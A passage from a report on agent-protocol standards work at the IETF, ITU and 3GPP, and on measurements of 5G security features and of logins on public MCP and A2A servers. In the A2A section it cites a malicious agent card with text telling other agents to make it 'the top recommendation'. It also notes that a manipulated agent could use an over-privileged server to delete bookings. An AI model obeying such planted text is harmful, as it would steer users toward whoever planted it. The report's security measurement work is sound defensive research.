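Several months later, the authorisation work was still divided among competing proposals. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide to them, describes two named AAuth. Dick Hardt's now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. A third effort belongs to WIMSE, an IETF working group on software identity. The proposals come from different standards bodies and design traditions, which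 can explain why there are so many without national rivalry.

It was even less clear who would address ownership of agents. Naveed Ihsanullah observed in Vienna that the charter used auditing and revocation to justify the work, but that sessions end and credentials expire. An audit is useful only if it identifies who was responsible for the agent. WIMSE and OAuth deal with credentials for running software, which may disappear long before a victim complains. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would list durable ownership as a gap or assume that somebody else had covered it. Thomas Hardjono said the American Bar Association was interested in the same question because of legal liability.

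Pamela Dingle said that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available, and she listed revocation among the items possibly missing from the charter. For example, an assistant might pass a booking to a travel agency's agent and then go offline. If the traveller then withdraws permission from another device, the agency needs to know that the withdrawal is genuine and which of its tasks to stop.

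Participants paid little attention to human approval. One of the six patterns the backers presented was a long task that pauses at an authorisation checkpoint, but the minutes record no dispute about whether a person must give that authorisation. This fits the bargaining model, in which neither side has a reason to fight over approval prompts. It could also mean that nobody at the meeting thought the protocol should cover approval prompts.

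In a separate proposal on logging, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) argues that current logs and login systems each capture only part of what happened. The airline's log may contain a purchase at two o'clock, but an audit record should also connect that purchase to the person who started the errand, the authority behind each step and any change in permissions along the way. The proposal would define a common format for such records and a way for companies to share the information that connects them.

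The design has to address privacy, because a record that lets an investigator trace a booking across five companies could let any of those companies trace it too. The agenda for the November session included privacy and the difference between logging and auditing.

The pattern was similar for discovery, the question of how agents find each other. At a session in Vienna on 21 July, the backers of a group called DAWN proposed to leave trust out of its charter. Sardar, who had objected in Shenzhen, said this did not make much sense, since some of the agents people discover across the internet will be malicious. Rachid Bouziane wanted to define trust before discovery. According to IETF (2026), Éric Vyncke, the area director who oversaw the session, insisted on a narrow scope so that the group would not try to "boil the ocean".

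Others thought the scope was still far too wide. Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable and wanted to limit the work to a single organisation, where a boundary of trust already exists. Participants also disagreed about a proposal to find agents through the domain-name system. Farrell doubted that it could answer a request such as finding an MRI scan, and Eric Rescorla called the question "comically premature". The session ended without a recorded poll, and Vyncke was unsure whether a working group would follow.

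A feature moved to another group can still be standardized, and a specialist group may handle it better. The LTE phone standard shows that a modular design can keep security work separate from disputes about other parts. The danger is that each charter relies on another group's unfinished work. An agent could find a seller under one specification and hold a session with it under another before any specification defines who is responsible for the seller. The participants gave technical reasons for moving features to other groups, mainly the size of the problem, and nobody in the notes of the three sessions blamed another country.

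### What an agent gateway would see

The plan for agent gateways, called Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC), bears most directly on control. Its editor is Aijun Wang of China Telecom, a state-owned operator. The eight people who proposed the June 2026 version included staff from Huawei, Alibaba and IBM.

In this design, an agent registers with a gateway, probably run by a network operator or cloud company. *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)* (Wang, 2026) lists the gateway's functions. For example, to book a flight, a traveller's assistant connects to its gateway, which keeps a record of the assistant's abilities and current state. The assistant asks for a ticket seller, and the gateway selects one by its abilities and forwards the request. If the seller is registered with another company's gateway, the two gateways exchange descriptions and policies and establish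 trust.

The operator would therefore know which agents are connected, what kinds of help they ask for and which other agents they deal with. It could refuse to register an agent, hide its description, send the agent's customers elsewhere or block its requests. How much of the agents' conversation it could read depends on the version. The draft by Sun and colleagues, one of the DMSC documents, mostly keeps the gateway out of the conversation. *Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration Infrastructure architecture* (Li and Wang, 2026), a China Telecom design, gives the network a larger role, and its control and forwarding functions actively take part in the agents' collaboration.

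Wang argues for a standard because companies already sell agent gateways, but there is no common way for agents to connect to them or for gateways to share information. Existing systems based on agent cards rely mainly on a central registry or directory. A network of gateways would divide the registry's work among many operators, and a customer could in principle choose between them.

There is also a safety argument for gateways. A gateway can stop a fraudulent agent even if its owner ignores every voluntary rule, and keep logs that neither the buyer's agent nor the seller's can alter. A hospital might well want all its agents to go through one. Small companies that can't check each new agent themselves could rely on the gateway's operator to do it.

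The first objection is that the internet may not need such a standard at all. The IETF's published agenda for the DMSC session in Vienna included establishing where a gateway is necessary and where it is merely convenient. It also included "overlap guardrails" against work on discovery, sessions, login and identity, because a gateway touches all of them. During the agentproto session, Mark Nottingham asked why it was better to build context management into a protocol than to leave it to the endpoints, the programs at either end. That question applies even more to DMSC, because if the two agents can identify each other and keep signed records, an operator in between may add little protection in return for what it learns.

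Under the bargaining model, a gateway is also contentious because it shifts control. A company can run one for its own staff without affecting anybody else, but if foreign agents can reach customers only through an operator's gateway, the operator and its government can decide which ones get in. Wang's request lists AIP among the open-source projects that implement the work, so an IETF standard for gateways could also give China's national protocol an international basis.

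The plan became somewhat less ambitious between the two requests. *Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration(DMSC)* (Wang, 2026), the first request, last updated in February, proposed a working group to write guidelines and the "necessary protocol extensions". The IETF declined it. The June version was only a request for a discussion of whether gateways were suitable for standardisation, and it stated that the session would not form a working group. The session took place in Vienna. Hayes wrote that DMSC ended in a "quiet exit". This account is weak evidence of the mood in the room, given the mistake about agentproto, but it is consistent with the June request's modest aim.

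The February refusal isn't good evidence of hostility to China. Forkast, which published Hayes, reported that the IETF's leadership had also declined an earlier proposal, unrelated to gateways, for finding agents through domain names.

### The ITU and 3GPP

A sponsor that cannot get a gateway standard from the IETF may try another standards body, as Huawei did with New IP. One of the two telecom bodies has shown more interest in agents than the other.

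At 3GPP, companies are studying how agents might use 6G networks. Wang cites 3GPP's study of 6G use cases as a reason for DMSC, and speakers from the Chinese companies ZTE and China Telecom were due to present the mobile network side in Vienna. But Lionel Morand of Huawei told the Shenzhen session that 3GPP would not develop its own protocol solution. Its study of the protocol aspects would finish in September 2027, and Morand thought it would be good to have IETF work to refer to.

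This arrangement could give the IETF's choices more force than a voluntary specification normally has. If 3GPP refers to an agent protocol in its 6G standards, every network operator will have a reason to buy equipment that supports it. 3GPP's members could also agree first that mobile networks need gateways, then ask the IETF to supply the messages. 3GPP has long included wiretap functions in its standards, which the IETF refuses to do. An agent gateway in a mobile network would be a tempting place for another, although nobody in these meetings proposed it.

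In the Shenzhen notes, the ITU's main activity is in Study Group 17, which works on security. Arnaud Taddei said that the group planned three workshops, a week of work on content and a plenary meeting before July. Taddei pointed out that the group, unlike the IETF, has to deal with member states. In Vienna, Taddei suggested that agentproto use the ITU's work and avoid redefining identity and semantics, which others were already working on.

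Following that advice would save effort but give governments more influence over decisions on identity. A state that wanted every agent to carry a registered code would have a formal vote at the ITU but not at the IETF.

### Seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

None of these sessions could change MCP or A2A, which belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. Huawei and Lenovo joined the foundation in February 2026, and Alibaba had joined by August. Its membership has grown to 247, but the newcomers got no seats on the technical committee because those went to the eight top-tier members.

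The foundation did not need a rule about nationality to produce this result, since a European company that joined late is in the same position as Huawei. The effect on a Chinese official is probably much the same as that of deliberate exclusion, because the three companies can read drafts, offer code and argue for changes but must persuade others to accept them.

Even with a seat, a Chinese company that wanted to add a field to MCP, for instance for registered identity codes, would have to convince the protocol's lead maintainers. It could publish an optional extension without their agreement, but then each maker would decide whether to support it.

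### Nation or trade

The lists of backers give some support to two predictions about who backs which proposals. The first is that Chinese organisations support one set and American organisations another. The second is that companies support the proposals that suit what they sell. Network operators and equipment makers gain if important functions sit in the network, and makers of AI apps gain if those functions stay in their own software.

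| Proposal | Backers at Chinese organisations | Backers at Western organisations |
|---|---|---|
| agentproto, presenters in July | Three from Huawei, one each from Alibaba and China Mobile | Two from Cisco, one from Nokia |
| DMSC, request of June | Three from Huawei and its American arm Futurewei, one each from China Telecom, Alibaba, AsiaInfo and a Beijing university | One from IBM |
| AUDIT, request of May | None | One each from Ericsson and Microsoft; a third person gave no employer |

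The companies' line of business explains the agentproto debate better than geopolitical rivalry does. Cisco and Nokia compete with Huawei for the same customers and have gained from Western restrictions on it, yet engineers from all three argued together for a new network layer. Much of the resistance was about whether software makers needed it. Work on agent discovery may follow the same pattern. *IETF 126 Vienna Is Quietly Architecting the Three-Layer Stack for Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) lists Huawei, China Mobile, Nokia, Deutsche Telekom and the American company Infoblox as supporters of DAWN.

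The national explanation is stronger for gateways, since seven of the eight proposers worked for Chinese organisations. But most of those organisations also run or supply networks, so national and industry interests are hard to separate. If a large Western operator such as Deutsche Telekom or AT&T campaigned for gateways, the plan would look more like an industry interest that happened to begin in China. IBM's support is weak evidence for that view.

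Lists of backers are better evidence here than the votes, because shows of hands are anonymous and we can't tell how the Chinese or American participants voted on agentproto's scope. The minutes list employers for most presenters but for few people who spoke from the floor. A co-chair used an AI tool to compile the Vienna minutes from the note-takers' text, the chat and the slides, and marked the names and affiliations as provisional. A misattributed remark could easily put someone on the wrong side.

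Minutes also leave out whatever happens in private. The reported British pressure over GSM encryption became public only decades later. An engineer with similar instructions in Vienna could have argued for a smaller charter on technical grounds, and the instructions would not appear in the notes. Direct government representatives made up only 8 per cent of the IETF's wider community in a 2025 survey presented to the Vienna meeting (IETF, 2026), but state-owned operators such as China Telecom presumably count as industry.

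The notes of the three sessions contain only one direct remark about geopolitics, made near the end of the agentproto meeting. Grace Rachmany mentioned a large geopolitical shift and the growing influence of Southeast Asian and Chinese developers, and concluded that the IETF must be able to change its specifications quickly. Her remark has little in common with the language of dominance in American and Chinese policy.

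Companies can also avoid choosing a side. Alibaba belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, and one of its engineers said in Vienna that the company was deploying MCP. Other Alibaba staff presented agentproto and are named on the DMSC request, which cites AIP. Such a company can sell to customers of either protocol and would lose business if the two could no longer connect. It has less reason to care whether the connection conveys a traveller's spending limit or the fact that an identity has been revoked, unless its customers or a regulator ask for this.

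## Measurements of security features in deployed networks and agent servers

When a standard includes a safety feature, the companies that run networks and servers may never switch it on. Researchers can check this by recording what phones and base stations send each other, or by scanning the internet for agent servers that accept requests from anyone. They have studied mobile networks for longer. The 5G rules separate the features manufacturers must build from those operators must use.

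### Two protections in 5G

Every SIM card carries a permanent number that identifies the subscriber. On older networks a phone may send this number unencrypted, so someone with a fake base station can collect the numbers of nearby phones and recognise them later. *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)*, a NIST paper by Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026), explains how 5G can hide the number. The phone or SIM encrypts it with the home operator's public key, and only that operator can decrypt it. The encrypted version is different each time, so an eavesdropper can't use it to follow anyone. The subscriber's country and operator stay readable because other networks need them for routing, so a lone foreign visitor could still stand out.

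Phones and network equipment must support concealment of the subscriber's identity number, but operators decide whether to use it. They can also choose a "null scheme", in which the phone sends the number unencrypted in the format for concealed identities.

The other protection is integrity protection, which lets the receiver detect tampering. Encryption doesn't guarantee this, because an attacker who cannot read a message may still be able to change parts of it. 4G protects the integrity of signalling, the messages that set up and control a connection, but not of users' data. *5GMap* says the designers left it out mainly because of the extra load on the radio link. 5G phones and base stations must support it for users' data too, but operators may leave it off. Operators must use it for signalling, so comparing signalling with users' data gives a rough test of whether a binding rule makes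 a difference.

### What operators switched on

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement*, tested three Chinese operators in Beijing with a Samsung S20 and software that recorded its signalling. They ran the test three times a day for three days, with about 30 network registrations, 20 text messages and five calls in each run. All three operators protected signalling against tampering, as the standard requires. None protected users' data against tampering or concealed subscribers' permanent numbers, and only one encrypted users' data.

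But the operators did not follow every binding rule. 5G networks also give each phone a temporary identity. To prevent tracking, the standard requires operators to replace this identity at set times, including when the phone registers and after it responds to an incoming message. All three operators replaced it at registration, but none did so after the phone responded to a message.

*European 5G Security in the Wild* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2023) recorded the traffic of two operators in six Spanish cities. Both ran 5G radio on top of 4G core networks, the central systems that identify subscribers and route their data. This cheaper first stage of 5G does not support concealment of subscriber identifiers, which requires a "standalone" network with a 5G core.

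| Study | Networks | Permanent number concealed | Users' data encrypted | Users' data protected against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Three operators in Beijing, standalone in the centre | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Lasierra and colleagues | Two operators in Spain, 4G cores | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2, except for one operator in Tarragona | 0 of 2 |

Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues later found some progress. *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks* (2024) reports their tests of four private 5G networks that a large operator ran in a Spanish city. The one with a 4G core exposed the permanent number. At least one of the three standalone networks concealed it, which the paper describes as the first demonstration of the feature in a real 5G network. The paper gives only the best result among the three, so the other two may have done worse. By this generous measure,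 the standalone networks had four of five mandatory defences working properly and the fifth in a weak form. They used concealment, one of two optional defences, but not the other, encryption of radio signalling.

Paci and colleagues used a software-defined phone that presented each network with different lists of ciphers and recorded which ciphers the network accepted. They tested three of Italy's four main operators, mostly on 4G. Two of the three offered only null encryption for signalling between the phone and the core network. The standard allows this but recommends encryption.

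These studies cover at most nine operators in three countries, and the newest is from 2024. Standalone networks have probably spread since then, so concealment may now be more common.

### Old networks behind new ones

Bartock and colleagues warn that concealment gives no protection on 4G or earlier networks, so a subscriber with a new phone and a careful operator can still lose it when the phone falls back to an older network. Phones still connect to older networks so that their owners can get a signal in the countryside and abroad. 2G is the weakest of these networks, because a phone on 2G cannot check that a base station is genuine and some 2G ciphers are easy to break.

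Such moves between generations are routine. Nie and colleagues saw their phone register on a standalone 5G network at the edge of Beijing and then switch to a 4G core. Lasierra and colleagues cite an industry count of more than 176 commercial 5G networks at the end of 2021, only 22 of them standalone.

Connections between operators have a similar problem. Phone companies exchange signalling messages so that customers can make calls and receive texts abroad. Many still use SS7, which was designed when only a small group of telephone companies were connected and trusted one another. SS7 does not verify that a company asking for a subscriber's location has a good reason. Criminals have used it to intercept login codes that banks send by text. Operators filter out suspicious requests rather than refuse all SS7 messages, because refusing them all would cut off customers who travel to countries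 that depend on SS7.

Bridges between rival agent protocols could pass on weaknesses in the same way. Bridges between Western protocols already exist. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for a more secure agent protocol, mentions an IBM gateway that connects MCP, A2A and ordinary web services. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, notes that agents authenticate only to the next agent in a chain, not end to end. As in the example of the airline and the gateway, if the bridge accepts anonymous callers, the airline cannot tell who is buying the ticket, even if its own identity rule is strict.

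Refusing insecure connections should be easier for agents than for phones, because less is at stake when a connection fails. A phone that refused an insecure network might be unable to call an ambulance, whereas an assistant that refused an insecure bridge would only fail to book a flight, and the seller would lose some business.

### How many MCP servers ask for a login

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the best measurement of public MCP servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

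Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55 per cent let anyone use their tools without a login. Another 30.45 per cent used OAuth, the login system in MCP's optional authorisation rules, and 29 per cent used fixed keys or tokens. A fixed key keeps out strangers, but a leaked key may work for years, until somebody replaces it by hand.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which gave any caller access to more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses.

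Other studies report anything from widespread neglect to near-universal use of credentials, mostly because they measured different things.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, undated | 119 servers checked by hand, out of 1,862 found through Shodan | All listed their tools without a login |
| Skverer, October 2025 | More than 5,200 open-source server programs | 88% need credentials, 53% rely on fixed ones and 8.5% use OAuth |
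| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% had no login |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live servers from 11 sources | 91.8% did not use OAuth |
| Wiz, undated | Exposed servers in cloud systems | About 70% listed their tools to strangers, and about 42% returned real data |

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* tested whether servers would list their tools to a stranger, which is less serious than letting the stranger use them. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out that a well-built server can publish its list of tools and still refuse anonymous calls. Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025) examined code instead of contacting live servers. The servers probably use many of the credentials in that study to reach other services, such as an email account, rather than to check callers. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) counted only OAuth, so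 some of the 91.8 per cent without it may have had another kind of login. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70 per cent.

Total counts vary just as much. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 exposed servers with no authorisation, a third of the number Zhou and colleagues found five months later. In Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, the total rose from 12,520 services to more than 21,000 in about a week, but the company had just started scanning, so much of the increase probably came from better coverage. Several of these companies sell security products and benefit from alarming results.

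Two of the scans also give different results for which version of MCP the servers use. Censys found 89 per cent on the March 2025 version, while Wiz found nearly all on the original 2024 version, which had no authorisation rules. In both versions, the client first proposes a version, and the server agrees if it supports that version. Each scan may therefore have mostly recorded the version it proposed. If so, many servers accept both versions.

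### What the scans miss

Internet scans cannot reach servers on people's own computers or inside company networks, where many MCP servers run. They also count an unused server the same as one that handles millions of requests. A 40 per cent share of open servers therefore does not mean that 40 per cent of agents' actions lack protection.

Many public servers are also short-lived. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one scan and found that 41.6 per cent of them had disappeared three days later. Any single scan will therefore include many hobby projects that will soon be offline.

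Scans also don't measure human approval or logging, which outsiders usually cannot detect. Wiz notes that many servers don't record the instructions they receive, and that a harmful request can look almost the same as a normal one to the systems behind them. Both features could be missing more often than logins are, and these figures would not show it.

### Permissions wider than the job

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, examined 254 public MCP servers that give agents access to databases. They compared the database rights specified in each server's setup instructions with the operations its code performs, using three levels: reading data, changing data and administering the database. For 207 servers (81.5 per cent), the instructions specified a higher level than the code needed.

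Forty-seven asked for full administrator rights, although 31 of those only read data and added new entries. One recommended an administrator account for a program that read just three tables of descriptive information. The researchers also found working passwords or other credentials written into the public code of 46 of the 254.

The database cannot correct this, because it can check only that the account is valid, not what the server is supposed to do. If a fare-search server has administrator rights, a manipulated or mistaken agent could make it delete the airline's bookings. A careful company might ignore the instructions and create an account with fewer rights, so the 81.5 per cent figure measures bad advice, not necessarily bad installations. Some servers may also perform operations not visible in their code, which would make a few of the requests reasonable.

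### A2A and Chinese platforms

Public A2A agents are still rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for agent cards on 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. Two reviewers judged 282 of them harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent and included text telling other agents that it "should be the top recommendation". Signing the card would not have helped, since the agent's owner appears to have written the text.

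The scan checked registered domains, so it may have missed cards on subdomains, and it could not detect agents inside companies. It also accepted only cards with every field that version 1.0 requires, which may have excluded older cards. The researchers focused on whether the cards' text was trustworthy and did not report how many cards were signed.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents. Twenty supported MCP, and six, all business platforms, supported A2A. Only seven published stable details that websites could use to recognise them. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, so the others are easier to impersonate.

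There is much less evidence from China. Of the 7,697 MCP services that Censys could reach by IP address, it located 950 in China and 3,057 in the United States. These figures don't measure how well the owners protect their servers. None of the studies measured how many agents follow AIP's strict identity rules.

### Why features stay off

Cost and compatibility explain much of the 5G record on security features. In the 2018 conference talk *Bye Bye IMSI Catchers*, Huang explained that operators may leave a subscriber's permanent number unencrypted because concealing it requires new SIM cards, and they may be unable to make all their customers switch. Standalone 5G networks also need a new core network.

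For MCP servers, the burden of limiting database access is mostly in the setup. Ma and colleagues built a program that blocks any database operation outside a server's assigned role. It added 28 millionths of a second to the average query, too little for a user to notice, and reduced the number of queries the system could handle by 13.6 per cent. Creating a separate account with narrow rights for every server takes more work than copying one powerful password, because someone has to coordinate the server, its installation and the database.

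Padilla notes that popular hosting services by default give each new server a public web address without requiring a login. A developer who follows the standard steps can therefore put an open server on the internet without deciding to.

Poor enforcement lets these choices last. Subscribers cannot see whether their operator conceals their number, so Paci and colleagues want technically skilled customers to be able to check. After the Beijing tests, the operators' trade association said only that it would discuss the findings with the three companies.

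### Neglect or rivalry

Commercial neglect appears to remove more protection than geopolitics does. The studies contain no evidence that a government asked the owners of 3,233 MCP servers to leave out a login. Operators in both China and Spain left subscribers without the same two 5G protections, which would be surprising if national rivalry determined which protections operators enable.

The comparison between the two countries is limited because the Spanish networks could not conceal identities, whereas the Chinese operators had standalone networks that could. China's main operators are also state-owned, so the government could have ordered them to use concealment. It may have had little reason to, since police in many countries use fake base stations. In that case, its inaction would reflect an interest in policing rather than geopolitical rivalry.

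The known reasons for making these features optional are practical. Concealment needed new SIM cards, and integrity protection put a load on the radio link. Zhou and colleagues attribute MCP's initial lack of login rules to its origins as a tool for people's own computers. That decision was made in 2024, before Washington and Beijing had published policies on agent standards. Defenders of the geopolitical explanation can argue that rivalry weakens security earlier, when committees settle their disagreements by making features optional, as the bargaining model predicts. Private pressure on the 5G committees is also still possible, as the GSM engineers' later accounts show.

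Even if rivalry were the only reason MCP makes login optional, it could not explain every server without a login. Some owners would ignore a mandatory login rule, as the Chinese operators ignored the binding rule on temporary identities.

Rivalry could also affect network security by raising operators' costs. An operator that has to replace Huawei equipment for political reasons has less money for a standalone core. None of the field studies tested for this effect.

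The number of affected systems also doesn't show how hard the damage is to undo. A network operator can switch concealment on, and the owner of an open MCP server can add a login in an afternoon. But a power company that bought TETRA radios with the deliberately weakened cipher could not fix the cipher itself. Deliberate weakening therefore leaves careful users less able to protect themselves, even though neglect affects more systems.

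### What raised adoption

Rules that require operators to use a security feature worked best in the Beijing data, where all three operators protected signalling against tampering. Nie and colleagues therefore recommend requiring operators to use concealment and integrity protection for users' data. The failure to replace temporary identities, like the long-ignored ban on the GPRS cipher GEA-1, suggests that someone would also have to test for compliance.

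New equipment also helped. The Spanish operator's standalone networks came with concealment, but its network with a 4G core did not. The effect of official advice is less certain. An advisory group to the US telecoms regulator recommended in 2021 that American operators use concealment, but none of these studies measured whether they did.

Business customers seem to have had some influence on MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues began with 1,118 servers that used OAuth and allowed apps to register themselves, but strict company access controls prevented them from testing 316. In their final sample of 119, 96.6 per cent had flawed registration. That figure excludes some of the best-protected servers and all those without self-registration.

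Better defaults may be the fastest way to protect the remaining servers. A few hosting companies could make logins common on agent servers, as free certificates and browser warnings made HTTPS common on websites. Censys found that seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Tencent, hosted about 41 per cent of the MCP services it detected. If these companies required a login on every new server unless its owner opted out, the change could spread quickly because many servers are replaced within days. It would reach servers in both China and the United States without an agreement between their governments.
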